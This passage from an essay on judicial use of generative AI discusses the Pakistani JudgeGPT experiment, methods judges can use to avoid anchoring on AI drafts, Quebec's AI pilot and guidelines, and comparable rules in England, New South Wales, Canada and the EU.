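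The largest experiment with working judges shows what they do with such a tool, though it did not test for either bias. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The largest group, 1,197 judges, got six lectures on using JudgeGPT and access to the chatbot, which combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of Pakistani rulings and statutes. Another 180 judges got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

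Districts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases, about 1,850 a year or 6.3% at the median level of exposure. The rate of appeals did not rise. An AI grader compared opinions by the same judge from before and after the experiment, and rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for the trained judges and 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers, taken together, agreed with the grader about 71% of the time. But higher courts have had little time to reverse any of these rulings, and a GPT grader may simply favor prose that GPT helped write.

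The training also led judges to use the chatbot more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers are harder to catch. So a court can influence how its judges use AI without banning anything.

### Writing down the outcome first

In the tenant's case, for example, the judge writes half a page on the afternoon of the hearing, before she opens any AI tool. She records that the tenant loses because three months of silence rules out good cause. She also notes which testimony convinced her that the tenant could have made contact, and what evidence would change her mind. She asks for a draft only after the court's system has saved her note with a timestamp.

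The note protects her role in deciding the case. It is also better evidence than memory, which was all Colombia's Constitutional Court had when it asked Judge Padilla whether he had decided before consulting ChatGPT. If each note takes ten minutes, the judges in the Pakistani experiment, who decided an average of 115 cases a month, would spend about nineteen hours a month writing them. A court could reasonably require notes only in contested cases.

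Notes could also make some rulings worse, because people tend to defend an answer once they have committed to it. A court should therefore treat notes as provisional and never hold a change of mind against the judge.

A busy judge may soon type "no good cause, tenant loses" in every file. This would be harder if she were asked to include something she learned at the hearing and could not have learned from the papers. An AI summary can also influence her before she writes the note. If the summary she used to prepare for the hearing mentioned the tenant's silence but not the hospital's rule against phones, it has already shaped what she thinks the case is about, so she has to read the papers as well.

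### Asking the AI to argue the other side

Once the note is on file, the judge asks the AI for the best case for the tenant. She doesn't say which way she leans, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. The AI might argue that the statute never mentions notice, that the landlord's messages suggest he had heard about the hospital, and that other courts have excused silence during serious illness. She checks that the rulings it cites exist, answers each point in a line or two, and then keeps or changes the outcome.

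This mainly protects her endorsement of the reasons, because she has seen them challenged and still accepts them. It may also make her more accurate. If she gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong alone, and the objections lead her to correct 30% of her mistakes (60) and reverse 5% of her correct decisions (40), she ends up with 180 errors. But the more accurate AI in the earlier example of reviewing AI drafts would get only 100 cases wrong, so a court that keeps her in charge this way accepts 80 more wrong rulings than if it used that AI alone.

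A judge might write "considered and rejected" beside every objection without reading it. A court can count how often objections change an outcome. If they never do in 300 contested cases, either she is nearly always right the first time or she isn't reading them. To find out which, the court could occasionally include an objection that rests on an invented case, and tell her it was a test before the ruling goes out. Airports test their security staff similarly, with false images of weapons.

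### Drafts for both sides

In a close case, the judge could ask for two complete rulings, one evicting the tenant and one letting the tenant stay, much as Volokh's AI would write the best opinion for each outcome. She would read them in random order and mark the sentence where the draft she rejects goes wrong. Seeing both drafts protects her from anchoring on one.

Reading two drafts takes twice as long, and it can make an easy case look close. A tenant who had simply stopped paying would get a polished draft in his favour, which might tempt a judge who felt sorry for him. She may also prefer a draft because it is better written. Because both drafts come from the same model, they may leave out the same point. If neither mentions whether the tenant could use a phone in hospital, the judge has to think of it herself, so she still needs to write her note first. The method becomes a formality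 if she reads only the draft that agrees with her note.

### Letting the AI edit only what the judge wrote

Lord Justice Birss, who put a paragraph from ChatGPT into a judgment in 2023, now uses AI to check his finished judgments. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he uploads them to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies and unclear passages. It is sometimes wrong, but he finds it extremely helpful, and he hinted that having it write rulings from scratch would go too far.

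A judge who works like this is the author in all four senses. The British writing study supports the method, because the distortion was roughly half as large when the AI started from a full paragraph, though it did not disappear. If the judge writes, "With some hesitation, I find that her silence rules out good cause," an AI might change it to, "Her silence plainly rules out good cause." The outcome is the same, but the judge's hesitation would have shown the tenant's lawyer that an appeal might be worthwhile. It is safer for the AI to list the problems and leave the judge to fix them.

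This method saves little time, since the judge still writes the whole ruling. That may be one reason why, according to LawNext, only 2.7% of the federal judges in the American survey used AI to edit documents they file in cases. The method becomes a formality when "editing" means turning three lines into nine pages. Courts could set a simple rule that edits may not add a fact, a reason or a citation, and software could check this by comparing the two versions.

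### Defending the ruling aloud

Before signing, the judge could close the file and spend five minutes explaining the ruling to a colleague. She would have to say why three months of silence matters, why the illness does not excuse it, and which evidence she believed. This prepares her to answer for the ruling and tests whether she accepts its reasons. If she cannot explain a paragraph, she should rewrite it or take it out.

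The main drawback is that this takes up the colleague's time, which a judge who sits alone in a small town may find hard to get. She could instead announce the outcome and her main reasons in the courtroom before any AI drafts the written version. That gives the tenant an immediate explanation and leaves a record, but it puts pressure on a judge who needs a night to think.

A judge who speaks well can defend a ruling she never really considered, and a colleague who needs the same favour tomorrow may not press her. He will learn more if he changes a fact of the case. If he asks whether the tenant would have won by telling the caretaker, she cannot recite the answer from the draft.

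### Deciding some cases without AI

A court could also randomly pick one in twenty contested cases for judges to handle without AI. This would keep judges in practice and help the court see whether the drafts are influencing them. If judges evicted tenants noticeably more often with AI than without it, the drafts would probably be the cause, because only chance decided which cases got AI. One judge's 50 unaided cases would show little, because chance could move her eviction rate by 14 percentage points either way. With 1,000 unaided cases from twenty judges, the margin would fall to about 3 points.

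Some people will get a worse ruling as a result. If AI objections cut a judge's errors from 200 to 180 in every 1,000 cases, deciding 50 cases without them adds about one wrong ruling. The harm may be greater in routine cases. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined debt cases that creditors had won because the debtor did not respond. Four of the cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late, and the researchers estimate that the court may issue many hundreds of such mistaken judgments a year. Courts would do better to use AI in all such cases and reserve the lottery for cases like the tenant's, ideally where both sides agree to take part.

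The lottery fails if the judge consults the chatbot on her phone anyway. The court would then be comparing AI with AI.

### Logs and disclosure

The court's system can keep the judge's note, her instructions to the AI, the drafts and the final text in one log. The log should also record which version of the model she used, because a supplier's update can change how the tool behaves. It stays sealed unless an appeal court has a specific reason to open it, such as an invented precedent. Chubut's highest court would object that a judge's exchanges with a chatbot belong to her secret deliberations. Sealing the log would meet much of that objection, though a judge who knows that others may read her questions might ask fewer.

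Logs and disclosure help people hold the judge to account. A useful disclosure to the tenant would be specific: "I decided this case and wrote the section on good cause. An AI prepared the payment history, which I checked against the landlord's ledger." The judge could write this in a minute, but may lose some of the public's trust by admitting it, as other people do when they disclose AI use. Courts that want honest disclosure should therefore not treat it as an admission of fault.

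Disclosure of AI use easily becomes a stock phrase. In its *Guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in the judicial activities*, Quebec's labour tribunal requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI to add a fixed sentence stating that AI generated "at least part of the content", without identifying which part. The tribunal's judges may not let AI decide or analyse evidence for them, but they have no such disclosure duty.

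No judge could use all of these methods in every case. For a routine payment history, checking the AI's text against the ledger is enough. In the tenant's case, the judge should write her note, ask for objections and write the paragraph on good cause herself. The AI could then draft the rest.

### The Quebec pilot

The Superior Court of Québec, the province's main trial court, tried AI tools under tight restrictions. Its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) allowed help with language, translation, technical questions and finding passages in statutes or internal documents. The court set up the tools to refuse requests to write any part of a draft judgment, interpret a text or help with a decision.

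The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports the results of a 98-day trial that ended in March 2026. The court chose 22 judges, about 11% of its bench, from 42 volunteers. They had access to nine tools during the trial, some for only part of it. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because supporting the participants took too much work.

The judges held 893 sessions with the tools, 479 of them with the writing assistant. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 17 had used the tools to revise or rephrase text, and 84% said the tools had been useful without undermining their professional autonomy or judgment. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision. The court's safeguards may have worked, but these reports are weak evidence because people seldom notice when they have been anchored. The participants were also volunteers,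 and the court measured their opinions of the tools but not the quality of their rulings.

The Superior Court of Québec found fewer than ten invented answers, but it could count only those that someone noticed. In the court's tests, the citation tool made up the first name of a journal article's author. Some judges worried that they would come to rely on the tools and check less. The court recommended wider use, with long-term monitoring for this problem. It had to delay the launch by several weeks when Microsoft replaced the underlying model, because staff had to test every tool again.

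### Quebec's common guidelines

La Presse reported in March 2026 that the Quebec ruling with fake case law may have been prepared with AI. The ruling predated the pilot. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the episode made work on rules already under discussion more urgent. On 4 September the province's four levels of court announced common guidelines in Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026).

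The full text of the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* is stricter in one way than the news coverage suggests. It is also looser, because the courts call the guidelines recommendations, although some of the wording reads like a ban. Under the guidelines, judges should not use AI to analyse facts, assess credibility, settle the outcome or write the analytical part of their reasons. They may use it for a chronology of facts they have already identified, a purely descriptive summary, or a search within a document. Once a judge has checked such a text in full, it can go into the descriptive part of a ruling. The tenant's judge could therefore let an AI draft the payment history but not the paragraph on good cause.

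The guidelines are stricter on editing. According to press reports, judges may have AI correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written. But the same provision excludes draft judgments, and another bars judges from giving drafts or case notes to any AI tool. That leaves letters, speeches and perhaps rulings already issued. A Quebec judge who followed Birss's method would go against the guidelines. The courts' main concern is that they have no approved, secure tool, so they may relax this rule if they get one.

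Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), agrees that judges should not delegate decisions but thinks the line between describing and evaluating is unworkable. He is partly right, because any summary of the tenant's testimony leaves something out, and choosing what to leave out means judging what matters. But a judge can check whether a chronology matches the ledger, whereas no document shows whether it includes the right events. That difference is a reasonable basis for a rule.

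Shniger also points out that AI is good at finding inconsistencies, but the guidelines don't let judges use it for this. A judge also can't ask an AI to attack her reasoning or to draft for both sides. The courts wanted to keep AI away from judges' reasoning, but the guidelines also deprive judges of useful criticism of it.

An optional checklist at the end is close to the note described above. It covers whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using the tool's text as a starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier thinking. The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec state that the checklist is not binding.

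### Other rules

In the rest of Canada, most courts have no detailed rules for judges. Mach (2026) surveyed 51 courts for *Canadian Lawyer* and received 21 replies. Eleven courts said they follow the Canadian Judicial Council's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024), and only three had rules for law clerks. Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal publishes AI summaries of its rulings. It started with a pilot in which the judge who chaired the panel had to approve each summary.

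Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure* describes the interim principles that the Federal Court of Canada set out in December 2023 for its own use of AI. Under its September 2025 guidelines, according to Mach, the court will not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public. This plainly excludes version D, but it is less clear whether it excludes version B, in which a judge makes the ruling and an AI writes it. The court already uses AI to help its translators, and staff check the results.

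England and Wales give judges more freedom. Under the Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), still current in August 2026, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name and must always read the underlying documents, but they don't generally have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment. The guidance accepts AI summaries but advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason is already out of date, given how well recent models applied the law in the accident experiment. A better reason is that the judge has to do the analysis herself if the decision is to be hers.

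New South Wales took the strictest approach. In November 2024, the state's chief justice published guidelines under which judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons, to analyse evidence for those reasons, or even to proofread a draft judgment.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems more than judges. It treats systems as high-risk if they help courts to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. High-risk systems must keep logs, and the people overseeing them must be able to stay alert to automation bias. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. A system that only improves work a person has already completed can fall outside the high-risk class, so Birss's kind of checking might be exempt. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission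 proposed postponing them for court systems until December 2027 at the latest.

| Court or law | AI writing the analysis in a ruling | AI editing the judge's own draft | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec's courts | Not recommended | Not recommended | Recommendations, August 2026 |
| England and Wales | Legal analysis not recommended | No specific rule; Birss does it with a secure tool | Guidance, October 2025 |
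| New South Wales | Judges should not allow it | Judges should not allow it | Guidelines, November 2024 |
| Federal Court of Canada | No AI rulings without public consultation | Unclear | Guidelines, September 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Permitted, with high-risk duties | Permitted, perhaps with lighter duties | Law in force since 2024, with a proposed delay to the high-risk duties |

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has also drafted guidelines for courts. Under them, generative AI output would never be binding and everyone would have access to a human judge. Version B meets both conditions. Version C could too, because a human judge still signs the ruling, even if without thinking about it.

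Nearly all of these rules cover which tasks a judge may give to an AI. Apart from Quebec's optional checklist, they barely address the order in which she works, though the risk of anchoring is greatest when she reads a draft before deciding. A court could require judges in contested cases to write a short note before any draft, and still let them use AI freely afterwards. That requirement would still make sense once the tools had improved, unlike a ban based on their poor security or weak legal reasoning.
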